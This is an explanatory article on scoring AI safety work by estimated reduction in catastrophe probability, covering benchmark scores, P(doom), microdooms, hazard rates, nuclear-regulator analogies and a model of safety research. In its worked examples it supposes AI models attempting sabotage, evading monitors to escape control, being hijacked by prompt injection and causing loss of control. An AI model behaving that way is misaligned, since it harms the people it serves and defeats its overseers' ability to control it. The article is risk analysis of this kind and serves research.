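# Expressing AI safety progress as estimated reduction in catastrophe probability

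## What it means to measure AI safety by catastrophe probability

Catastrophe probability is the estimated chance that a defined catastrophe, such as human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI), happens within a stated period. People mostly quote such estimates to convey how dangerous they think AI is, but they can also use them to measure safety progress. They would then judge a new training method, monitoring system or treaty by how much it lowers the probability, and count any increase from a more capable model as a setback of the same size.

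Measuring AI safety by catastrophe probability is appealing because safety, unlike capability, has no agreed scale of its own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates each task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave time horizons on software work of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, though the confidence interval on the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities that matter for AI research and development were also getting harder to measure.

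The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It can do this because the benchmarks rank models in a mostly similar order. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation across 17 of them is 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. Even benchmarks from different categories correlate at 0.68.

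Safety results come as a list of separate findings, and there is no agreed way to combine them into a total. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside test of prompt injection, in which planted instructions hijack a model while it works. The model came slightly behind an earlier one on alignment, which is roughly how well a model's behaviour fits what its developers intend. It also had problems in some areas of child safety, which a change to its standing instructions largely fixed.

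### Three ways to keep score

Suppose a lab replaces an old model with a new one. In safety tests that give each model chances to break its instructions and do damage, the old model does so in 10 percent of trials and the new one in 2 percent. The new model is also much more capable, scoring 150 on Epoch's index compared with the old model's 130.

Measured by test results, the lab has cut misbehaviour by a factor of five. This measure is useful because anyone with access can rerun the tests, compare models on them and notice when a new version gets worse. But the score doesn't measure how much damage a failure does. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79 percent rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled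 reason for the levels. Halving a toxicity score also doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users, since few researchers have checked how such scores relate to harm.

Most scores also ignore how often a dangerous situation comes up. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 98 percent of test requests about self-harm and 85 percent of those for sexual content, which looks like a modest difference. Multiplied out, the rates give about one unrefused request in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for the second, about one in 800, which does not follow from its own inputs.)

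A more capable model can be worse on safety even if it is better at everything else. GPT-2, an early and weak language model, cannot help anyone design a weapon, so its refusals hardly matter. GPT-5 is capable enough that its refusals matter a great deal, and Yu and colleagues observe that one may judge it the worse model for that reason. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise found that severity weighting is rare in benchmarks for AI agents, which act on a computer as well as answer questions. It also lists several benchmarks with preliminary evidence that more capable models misbehave more or are more vulnerable to attack.

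Another approach scores safety relative to capability. Many safety scores rise simply because models improve in general, and *Safetywashing* (2024) warned that developers can therefore advertise a larger model as progress on safety. The paper recommends that researchers report how strongly each safety benchmark correlates with capability. It favors measuring differential safety progress, which is the improvement in safety properties relative to overall capability. This filters out gains that a larger model would have brought anyway.

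However, a ratio of safety to capability depends on where the capability index puts its zero, which is arbitrary. The invented lab's models pass 90 and then 98 percent of safety trials. Dividing by their index scores of 130 and 150 gives 0.69 and then 0.65, so the ratio seems to catch the danger, but only because of the scale chosen. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the group chose to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Had it chosen 1,130 and 1,150, the index would carry the same information, but the lab's ratio would rise from 0.080 to 0.085. The size of a step on the index is just as arbitrary. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where ten points at one end of the scale need not be the same amount of ability as ten points at the other.

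Safety can also be expressed as a gap, which avoids the division. In the essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, compares a developer's capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built so far, with its safety range, which extends to the most powerful system it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the range. Unlike a test score, this comparison shows whether the invented lab has gone past what it can handle. But Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that safe deployment is a matter of degree and that the limit of the range needs a fixed standard, such as a given probability of failure, so the gap already depends on a probability.

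The remaining option is to estimate the probability of catastrophe and measure how it changes. Suppose the lab's tests mirror real use well, so that the chance of a serious sabotage attempt during a year of use is 10 percent for the old model and 2 percent for the new one. The old model was too weak to get far, so an attempt had a one in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with one in 100 for the new model. The yearly probability of catastrophe has then risen twentyfold, from 0.001 percent to 0.02 percent, even though the lab's safety scores improved fivefold. If the new model attempted sabotage as often as the old one, the probability would be 0.1 percent, so the safety team's work reduced it by 0.08 percentage points.

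In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model as apparently its best-aligned yet, but also as more capable and used more autonomously than any before it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights Anthropic's admission that the model also carried its greatest alignment-related risk to date. Anthropic compared the model to a careful, seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because the guide's skill takes them onto harder climbs.

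This reasoning is standard in safety engineering, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI and conclude that a capability score is an input to a risk model, never its output. A risk model is a chain of steps from an ability to a harm, with a number attached to each step. The lab's two-step multiplication is a very simple version. Touzet and colleagues distinguish a risk model from a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given use and need not estimate any probability.

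One drawback of the probability scale is that it leaves out harms less severe than the catastrophe. Yu and colleagues estimate, for illustration, that ChatGPT gives US teenagers about 100,000 responses a month on self-injury that fall short in empathy or understanding. Fixing all of them would leave the probability of human extinction about the same, but a safety test can measure the improvement. Another drawback is that experiments can't measure a catastrophe probability directly, so someone has to judge it.

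### What the number has to come with

The best-known catastrophe probability is P(doom), informal shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term comes from discussions on the web forum LessWrong and spread widely in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. A P(doom) figure given on its own is ambiguous, because it could answer any of several questions, and one person could reasonably give a very different probability for each. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists some of these questions: whether AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after someone builds an AI with general human-level ability, or shortly after someone builds a superintelligence.

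An estimate of catastrophe probability needs a definition of catastrophe. Philosophers use "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction but also a future in which people survive and permanently lose control to AI systems. A commenter on King's essay imagines two people who both expect humanity to lose control but not to go extinct. One reports a P(doom) of 90 percent and the other 5 percent because only the first counts loss of control as doom, and they mistakenly conclude that they disagree about the future.

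The probability of a catastrophe depends on the period it covers, because a longer period gives the catastrophe more chances to happen. A low figure for the next decade and a higher one for the century can therefore come from the same view of the danger.

The estimate also needs a baseline, which is the probability expected without the safety work under examination. Most quoted figures already include whatever the speaker expects governments and companies to do, so they don't show what any single measure achieves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this complaint in a thread reproduced in the forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. Yudkowsky argues that people should want an "action-conditional" figure, one that assumes a particular course of action, and adds that people with the same number may have wildly different models of how things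 work. One commenter disagreed with the wider attack on P(doom) and thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of an AI takeover without ever giving an overall estimate. The same commenter agreed that the useful numbers are conditional ones, which give the chance of a bad outcome given certain facts about how AI systems misbehave and a certain strategy against it.

Last, the reader needs to know who or what produced the estimate, such as a named forecaster, a panel or a mathematical model. A complete statement might be that a certain forecaster puts the chance that AI kills more than a billion people before 2040 at 5 percent, or at 4 percent if the leading companies adopt a specified monitoring scheme. Only a statement of that kind gives an estimate of how much the scheme reduces the risk, in this case by one percentage point.

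A statement of catastrophe probability should include who made the estimate, because these probabilities are subjective. No one can calculate them from the frequency of past AI catastrophes, as an insurer does with house fires. SIUE's *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability* describes probability on the subjectivist view as the "degree of belief held by a rational agent". The agent's beliefs must at least obey the axioms of probability, so a catastrophe before 2035 can never be judged more likely than one before 2040. They must also respond to evidence; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes learning as the updating of such beliefs. Two careful people can follow these rules, study the same evidence, and still settle on 2 percent and 20 percent.

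Philosophers have traditionally measured a person's degree of belief by offering bets. Someone willing to pay up to five cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains assigns rain a probability of 5 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* point out that this method fails for an event that no one can verify. Human extinction is close to such an event, since no one who bet on it would survive to be paid.

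### Why people want the scale anyway

In October 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers used this measure to explain his decision to join the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, despite being unsure how large the danger is. Jacob Tsimerman, who had received a Fields Medal that summer, had announced a move into AI safety and begun setting up the institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) argues that if mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, that is surely worth doing, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

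The calculation multiplies the world's population, a little over eight billion, by 0.001. "In expectation" means averaged over the possible outcomes. Most likely the mathematicians' work changes nothing, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it saves everybody. The figure counts only people now alive and assumes that the 0.1 percent is an absolute reduction, a tenth of a percentage point off the total risk. If the risk is 10 percent and the reduction is instead 0.1 percent of that risk, the result is about 800,000 lives.

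Measuring safety work by how much it reduces the probability of catastrophe, as Gowers does in his remark, has two attractions. The first is that it puts different kinds of work on one scale, so that a theorem, a monitoring tool and an international treaty could all be scored in the same unit. (Gowers reports Tsimerman's view that a treaty would do far more than the mathematicians, at least in the short term.) Some people use a finer unit, the microdoom, which is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. Gowers's reduction of 0.1 percentage points would be a thousand microdooms. The second attraction is that the measure partly avoids the dispute over how large the danger is, since taking 0.1 percentage points off a 30 percent risk saves as many lives as taking them off a 3 percent risk. But a reader who puts the whole risk at 0.01 percent cannot accept that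 anyone will remove ten times that much.

Catastrophe probability can fall without AI systems becoming safer. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three abilities that a civilisation needs. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer AI development, and to hold it back when safety requires that.

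All three can lower the chance of disaster, and the probability scale does not distinguish between them. If the invented lab had kept its new model switched off for a year, its catastrophe probability for that year would have fallen by more than the safety team ever reduced it. Whether that counts as safety progress depends partly on how the term is defined, but anyone using the scale should say which of the three caused the reduction. Risk evaluation complicates the measure further because it changes the estimate as well as the danger. A better evaluation may reveal a danger that was already there, which raises the estimate even though knowing about the danger makes people safer.

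To serve as a common scale for safety and capability, estimates of catastrophe probability must therefore be steady enough that small changes are meaningful. A reduction of 0.1 points means little if the same experts shift by ten points when someone rewords the question. The estimates must also translate into capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company or regulator requires stronger safeguards. For the invented lab, that would mean finding the point between 130 and 150 on the index at which the risk became unacceptable.

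## How to calculate a reduction in catastrophe probability

The simplest way to score safety work is to subtract. If P₀ is the baseline and P₁ is the catastrophe probability with the safety work, then

absolute reduction = P₀ − P₁

relative reduction = (P₀ − P₁) / P₀

If a monitoring system lowers the probability of catastrophe from 10 percent to 5 percent, the absolute reduction is five percentage points and the relative reduction is 50 percent. A drop from 0.10 percent to 0.05 percent is also a 50 percent relative reduction, but the absolute reduction is a hundred times smaller. Someone who hears only that a technique "halves the risk" can't tell these cases apart.

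The microdoom is a handier unit than the percentage point for small contributions, such as one extra researcher's career. One percentage point equals 10,000 microdooms. The microdoom resembles the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. According to Gizmodo's *Yes, there is such a thing as a “unit” of death*, Ronald A. Howard of Stanford University invented the micromort to break the risk of dying into small pieces.

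Engineers often count "nines" instead. A system that works 99.9 percent of the time has three nines of reliability. In general, a system with reliability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines. If reliability means getting through the period without a catastrophe, then k = −log₁₀ P, where P is the catastrophe probability, so a 10 percent probability is one nine and a 1 percent probability is two. In an example from *Nines of Reliability*, part of an online AI safety textbook, raising reliability from 62 to 63 percent adds only 0.012 nines, while raising it from 98 to 99 percent adds 0.30 because it halves the failures. Nines therefore measure relative reductions, and any halving of the catastrophe probability adds 0.30 nines.

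### Hazard rates

A 10 percent risk of catastrophe in each of 11 years makes a 69 percent risk overall, not 110 percent, because probabilities don't add up over time. The hazard rate, which does add up, is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard H is the hazard rate added up over the whole period.

To turn H into a probability, cut the period into many short slices of length Δt. If the hazard rate in a slice is h, the world gets through that slice with probability 1 − hΔt, which for a small enough slice is almost exactly e^(−hΔt). Multiplying the slices together adds the exponents, so the chance of getting through the whole period is e^(−H). Hence

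P = 1 − e^(−H), and in reverse, H = −ln(1 − P)

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard rate that stays at 1 percent a month. Over twelve months, the cumulative hazard is 0.12, which means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. Cumulative hazard and probability are nearly equal when risk is low, but the gap between them widens as risk grows. A probability of 10 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.105, and a probability of 75 percent to 1.386. Cumulative hazard can rise without limit, even though probability cannot exceed 100 percent.

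### The same work from two baselines

The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan uses the example to calibrate a model of AI development. The figure is the probability that humans irreversibly lose control over AI during the 18 months in which, at full speed, AI would go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything. Suppose a pessimist accepts 75 percent and an optimist puts the same risk at 10 percent. Developers then introduce a monitoring system that halves the cumulative hazard, followed by a training method that halves the remaining hazard.

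| Baseline and measure | Probability before | Probability after | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Microdooms | Nines gained | Halvings of hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, monitoring | 75% | 50% | 25 points | 33% | 250,000 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Pessimist, training | 50% | 29% | 20.7 points | 41% | 207,000 | 0.23 | 1 |
| Optimist, monitoring | 10% | 5.1% | 4.9 points | 49% | 49,000 | 0.29 | 1 |
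| Optimist, training | 5.1% | 2.6% | 2.5 points | 49% | 25,000 | 0.30 | 1 |

The pessimist credits the monitoring system with five times as many percentage points as the optimist does, although they agree about its effect on the hazard. This weakens one advantage of the scale. Gowers's 0.1 percentage points would save the same number of lives whatever the total risk, but whether a piece of work achieves that reduction depends heavily on the total risk.

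The credit each measure gets also depends on the order in which they are introduced. If the developers had introduced the training method first, the pessimist would have credited it with 25 points and the monitoring system with 20.7. Relative reductions also vary, though less. When the hazard is high, a world that avoids catastrophe in one month often suffers one later, so halving the hazard reduces the overall probability of catastrophe by less than half.

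Counting halvings of hazard avoids both problems. The number of halvings is log₂(H₀/H₁), where H₀ and H₁ are the cumulative hazards without and with the work. Each of the two measures counts as one halving, from either baseline and in either order, and together they count as two. Gan uses an equivalent scale for safety knowledge, where adding ln 2 (about 0.69) halves the hazard.

Halving the risk matters much less when the risk is already tiny. If the catastrophe is extinction and eight billion people are alive, cutting the risk from two microdooms (two in a million) to one saves 8,000 lives in expectation, while cutting it from 50 percent to 25 percent saves two billion.

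Halving the hazard once can lower the probability of catastrophe by at most 25 percentage points, from 75 percent to 50 percent. The reduction is smaller from a lower baseline because there is less risk to remove, and smaller from a higher one because so much hazard remains that catastrophe is still likely. From 99.9 percent, a halving brings the probability down only to 96.8 percent. Halvings are useful for comparing how well two methods work, but a funder who wants to save the most lives still needs to know the reduction in percentage points.

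Microdooms usually refer to existential risk over the whole future, which complicates the calculation further. Suppose the optimist thinks that if humanity gets through the 18 months, it will then face a later period with a 75 percent risk of existential catastrophe, which the monitoring system does not reduce. The total risk then falls from 77.5 percent to 76.3 percent. The system averts about 12,000 microdooms instead of 49,000, because in three quarters of the cases where it prevents a catastrophe during the 18 months, one happens later anyway.

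### Sharing credit between measures

Two safety measures that each halve the probability of catastrophe cut it to a quarter only if they work independently on the same hazard. Suppose two monitors each catch half of an AI system's attempts to escape control. If their catches are unrelated, a quarter of the attempts get past both. If they catch the same half, the other half still get through, and the monitor installed first gets credit for the whole reduction.

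Some measures only work together. An alarm is useful only if there is a procedure for shutting the system down, and people need the alarm to know when to use that procedure. Suppose the two together halve the hazard. An analyst who evaluates each measure by asking how much higher the hazard would be without it will credit each with the full halving, counting the same reduction twice.

When measures address separate sources of danger, the reduction credited to each again depends on their order, even if they don't interact. If half of the optimist's hazard comes from one company and half from its rival, and each company halves its own share, whichever acts first cuts the total hazard by a quarter, and the other then cuts what remains by a third. Subtracting hazards works better for such measures, since each company removes about 0.026 from the cumulative hazard regardless of who goes first.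 Halvings are still better for measures that scale down the same hazard.

If the score has to be in percentage points, one compromise is the Shapley value from game theory. It averages each measure's contribution over every order in which the developers could have added the measures. In the pessimist's case, the monitoring system and the training method would each receive about 22.9 points, which add up to the full reduction of 45.7. The Shapley value is difficult to calculate because it requires a probability estimate for every combination of measures, and ten measures have 1,024 combinations.

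### When the baseline moves

The examples so far left out new models, which in practice arrive while safety work is under way and can add to the danger. Suppose a new generation triples the optimist's cumulative hazard for the next period of equal length, from 0.105 to 0.316, and safety work halves it to 0.158. The catastrophe probability rises from 10 percent to 14.6 percent, but without the safety work it would have risen to 27.1 percent.

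More capable models added 17.1 points of risk and safety work removed 12.5, so the observed change is a rise of 4.6 points. The 12.5 points are the counterfactual reduction, which compares the outcome with what would have happened without the safety work. Yearly risk at the invented lab with the sabotage-prone models also rose despite its safety team's work.

Splitting the total this way counts the full effect of the capability increase before any safety work. It would be equally valid to count the safety work first. Applied to the old models, it removes only 4.9 points, and the capability increase then adds 9.5 points, which brings the total up to 14.6 percent. On the logarithmic scale, the order doesn't affect the split, because tripling the hazard always adds 1.58 doublings and the safety work always subtracts one, for a net increase of 0.58 doublings.

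The same safety work counts for 12.5 points on the dangerous new models and 4.9 on the older ones, so a company could improve its counterfactual score by building more dangerous models first. Publishing the observed change next to the counterfactual reduction would expose this.

A forecaster can track the observed change by answering the same question twice, first with 10 percent and later with 14.6 percent. The 27.1 percent requires a separate conditional forecast, or a calculation from a risk model with the safety work removed, because it is the probability in a hypothetical world with the new AI models but without the safety work.

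Even calculating the observed change requires forecasts that cover the same length of time. If the optimist's question always ends on the same date and the hazard rate is constant, the estimate drops from 10 percent to 5.1 percent once half the time has passed without a catastrophe. The monitoring system produced the same drop, but here no one has made anything safer. Asking each time about the next 18 months removes this effect, though the estimate will still change if the forecaster learns something new about an existing danger.

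### How nuclear regulators judge changes in risk

Nuclear regulators already make decisions by comparing risk with and without a change. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first issued Regulatory Guide 1.174 in 1998. Its third revision, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), covers requests by operators to change something a plant's licence depends on, such as a testing requirement. The operator estimates how the change would affect the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that damage the reactor core. This frequency is a hazard rate, and the guide sets limits on how much it may increase.

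| Change in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Clear decrease | The change meets this part of the guidance |
| Increase below 1 in 1,000,000 | The NRC considers it even if no one has calculated the total |
| Increase between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | The NRC considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| Increase above 1 in 100,000 | The NRC does not normally consider it |

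Similar limits, ten times stricter, apply to accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity before people nearby can be protected. The limits apply to absolute changes in risk, but how large a change can be considered depends on the total risk. At a total core damage risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, a reactor would have about a 0.4 percent chance of core damage over 40 years.

An analyst who estimates the change in risk rather than the total has fewer doubtful modelling assumptions to defend when the change affects only part of the plant's risk model. The same could be true of AI, where people might agree that a monitor catches half of all sabotage attempts while disagreeing about almost everything else. They would then agree on the number of halvings but, like the optimist and the pessimist, could still disagree on the number of percentage points.

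The NRC also expects operators to track the cumulative effect of their changes, since many small increases in risk could add up to a large one. An operator who combines several changes should not increase the risk from more likely accident triggers, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, in exchange for reducing the risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes, even if the total change in risk is acceptable.

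The NRC calls its numerical boundaries indicative and also requires safety margins and defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, partly because the calculation leaves out some failures. It calls this gap completeness uncertainty and considers its size difficult or impossible to determine. For example, analysts cannot yet explicitly include the effect of an organisation's performance, which would surely matter for an AI company too.

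In July 2026 the NRC proposed giving core damage frequency a larger role in its decisions. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2026) explains in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* that operators could make some changes without prior approval if core damage frequency rose by less than 1 in 2,000,000 per reactor-year and the total stayed below 1 in 10,000. They would still have to maintain defence in depth and safety margins. The committee broadly supported the proposal, citing decades of experience with peer review of plant risk models, but recommended early audits of how operators judge defence in depth and safety margins.

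Such small numbers are usable because there is a long record of ordinary failures. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) reports 136 failures in 61,363 attempts to start emergency diesel generators at US plants between 2006 and 2020. That is about one failure in 450 attempts, and the estimated 90 percent range for the failure probability is narrow, from 0.15 to 0.30 percent. Aatypical failure count of zero can also be used. Check valves, which let fluid flow one way, never failed to open in 44,791 attempts, from which Ma and colleagues estimated a failure probability of about 1 in 90,000. They also estimated how often equipment is out of service for maintenance and how often events occur that force a plant to shut down. The NRC uses these figures in its plant risk models.

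AI developers can count how often a model misbehaves in tests, but they have no comparable record of how often misbehaviour in real use starts a chain of events that could end in catastrophe, or of how often each safeguard stops such a chain. They also replace their models so quickly that an old model's failure rates may not apply to a new one. Gan observes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard, so the halvings in the worked example are assumptions.

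New reactor designs are a closer comparison to AI than the existing fleet, because they too have little operating history. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that existing rules reflect weaknesses found in conventional reactors and might not cover those of a new design. It suggested that new designs would need a separate assessment of defence in depth, even if they comply with the rules.

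## Models that convert safety research into lower risk

To credit safety work with a fall in catastrophe probability, someone needs a model of how the work lowers it. The roughest models go straight from headcount to microdooms. One of them, which its own creator called extremely naive, assumes that a safety field of ideal size, 100,000 people, would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points compared with no field at all. It puts the current field at 350 people and assumes logarithmic returns. A formula that reproduces its output is

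reduction from n people = 20 points × ln(1 + n) / ln(1 + 100,000)

Each doubling of the field lowers the probability of catastrophe by about another 1.2 percentage points, and one more person averts 49 microdooms. With eight billion people alive, a single career therefore saves about 390,000 lives in expectation.

The estimate depends heavily on how many people already work in the field. If the field had 3,500 people, one more would avert only about 5 microdooms. The field's ideal size matters much less, since raising it from 100,000 to ten million lowers the estimate for the next person from 49 to 35 microdooms.

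On this curve, the first 350 people have reduced the risk by about 10 percentage points, half of what 100,000 could achieve. A variant of the model divides that total among the current researchers, assuming that a tenth of them account for 90 percent of the impact. The average researcher then averts 286 microdooms and the median researcher 31. That average is almost six times the 49 microdooms that an extra researcher would avert, even though both figures assume the same workforce and nearly the same total reduction. A funder deciding whether to pay for another post needs the figure for an extra researcher. A linear variant, in which growth to 10,000 people reduces the risk by 10 points, puts that figure at about 10 microdooms.

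All these results scale directly with the assumed reduction, so halving the 20 points halves the microdooms. Someone who puts the total risk at 10 percent can't use the model as it stands, because the assumed reduction is larger than that total. The model also leaves out what the researchers discover, when they discover it, and how dangerous the AI systems are by then.

### A hazard rate with capability and safety in it

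Gan's model of AI development, the source of the two-baseline example, includes all three. It covers the takeoff period, the stretch of development that takes 18 months at full speed in that example. An index F measures capability and runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the pace is the amount F rises per month. Then

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

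h(F) is the state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world. It accrues every month, because a model in use keeps getting chances to act against its developers' intentions. k(F) is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it accrues per unit of capability gained. Gan compares them to the danger of each day spent high on a mountain and the danger of each stretch climbed.

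Because of this split, slower development lowers risk only if S grows enough in the extra time to outweigh the longer exposure to state hazard. If S stays the same, a lab that develops at half the pace spends twice as long at each level of capability, which doubles its total state hazard and leaves its total step hazard unchanged. During a complete pause, the step hazard disappears, but the state hazard of the existing model continues.

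Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of hazard by the same proportion, and in the basic version of the model it never becomes obsolete. Its growth depends on how the lab divides its computing power. At full speed, half goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Gan assumes that half of the usual safety learning needs no dedicated computing, since a lab also learns by studying models it has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the safety share to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth, and devoting all computing power to safety research raises it to 2.74 times the usual rate.

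Capability research accelerates because computing power doubles every six months and better models help build their successors. The first half of the capability index takes about 15 months at full speed, and the second half takes about three. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the total hazard falls in the second half. The monthly hazard rate rises from 0.0047 to 1.20. If it stayed at 1.20, the chance of a catastrophe within a month would be about 70 percent.

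### How much hazard a month of research removes

The model needs a value for the productivity of safety research, and no experiment provides one. Gan derives one by working backwards from two judgments in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The first is the pessimist's baseline, a 75 percent risk of losing control at full speed. The second is that this risk falls to around 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it.

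To turn the second judgment into an equation, Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause at the very start. Safety research continues at its usual 5 percent share during the pause, the growth of computing power stops, and development afterwards follows its original course exactly. If σ is the knowledge that a month of research adds, the pause has two effects on cumulative hazard:

- It multiplies all the hazard still to come by e^(−12σ).
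- It adds a year's exposure to the existing model, whose state hazard starts at 0.00235 a month and shrinks as knowledge grows.

The cumulative hazard at full speed is 1.386, and a 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511. The two effects together give 0.511 when σ is 0.0861. The year of research then multiplies later hazard by 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493, and the exposure while waiting adds 0.018. Since e^(−0.0861) is about 0.917, a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, and about eight months of it halves the hazard.

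The 8.3 percent is therefore a restatement of the 40 percent, plus the assumption about the pause. The same equation would give 3.6 percent a month if the AI Futures Project had written 60 percent, and 14.5 percent if it had written 20 percent.

### Staying under a hazard limit

Gan then asks how productive safety research would have to be for a regulator to promise both that the hazard rate never exceeds a limit and that no level of capability arrives more than a year late. The year stands for the time a rival would need to catch up. The limit is 0.0492 a month for three companies combined, close to the AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent a month for each company.

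Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit, so reaching the limit takes about 5.8 halvings. With all computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, for a total of at least 17.2 months. The promises allow 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. Safety research could therefore be somewhat less productive than the fit implies and still meet the limit in time, but if its productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value, no policy can keep both promises.

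Even a productivity of 0.57 is not enough, because a lab that gave every chip to safety for 30 months would never build the final model. Gan therefore looks for a workable plan, and finds one in which the lab spends a year on safety research alone. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original course of development with an eighth of its chips instead of half and put the rest into safety. The lab can keep both promises this way if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At exactly 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers get no service until month 30. It is not known whether another plan could succeed between 0.57 and 0.69.

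The plan relies on early lessons still applying to much stronger models. If half of that knowledge lost its value over the takeoff period, the plan would need the productivity of safety research to be higher than the fitted value.

### A difference in place of a ratio

The hazard equation also suggests how to put safety and capability on one scale. Taking the logarithm of the state hazard after safety knowledge gives

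ln(state hazard rate) = ln h(F) − S

Capability gains raise the logarithm of the state hazard and safety research lowers it, so both can be measured in doublings of the hazard. In Gan's full-speed scenario, capability gains alone would multiply the state hazard by about 1,200, which is 10.2 doublings. Safety research over the same 18 months offsets 2.2 of those doublings. The state hazard therefore ends 8 doublings higher than it began, even though safety knowledge grew every month.

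Dividing safety by capability would change the results considerably. Suppose capability goes from 0.5 to 1 on the index and safety knowledge also doubles, so the ratio S/F stays the same. The formulas in Gan's appendix put the state hazard without safety knowledge at 0.195 a month halfway up the index, which gives the following results.

| Constant ratio S/F | State hazard per month at F = 0.5 | State hazard per month at F = 1 | Change |
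|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.092 | 0.63 | Nearly seven times higher |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.052 | About twice as high |
| 6 | 0.0097 | 0.0070 | More than a quarter lower |

A lab that reported a steady ratio of safety to capability could thus be getting much more dangerous or somewhat safer. To keep the state hazard constant over this stretch, the lab has to add 2.67 to S, or 3.9 halvings, regardless of how much knowledge it started with.

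The hazard rate also depends on how fast a lab advances. In Gan's scenario, the step hazard at full speed always equals the state hazard, so a lab that stops advancing immediately halves its hazard rate, with no change in capability or safety knowledge. A scale built only from F and S would not reflect this reduction.

The weak point is h(F), which converts a capability score into danger. Gan chose its shape to put three quarters of the full-speed hazard in the second half of the index, and a different shape would change every figure in the table. The difference scale avoids the arbitrary zero of a capability index, but only because someone has already judged how dangerous each capability level is.

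### How much weight the inputs can bear

The AI Futures Project gave its probabilities "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. Gan likewise states that the scenario shows what those judgments imply and is not an estimate.

The 40 percent does not reflect a pause alone, because the AI Futures Project also expected its regime to give companies an incentive to withdraw a model caught misbehaving, choose designs that are safer but less efficient, and pay for closer monitoring. Gan attributes the whole improvement to a year of ordinary safety research when fitting productivity. If half of the improvement came from those other measures, the fitted productivity is too high.

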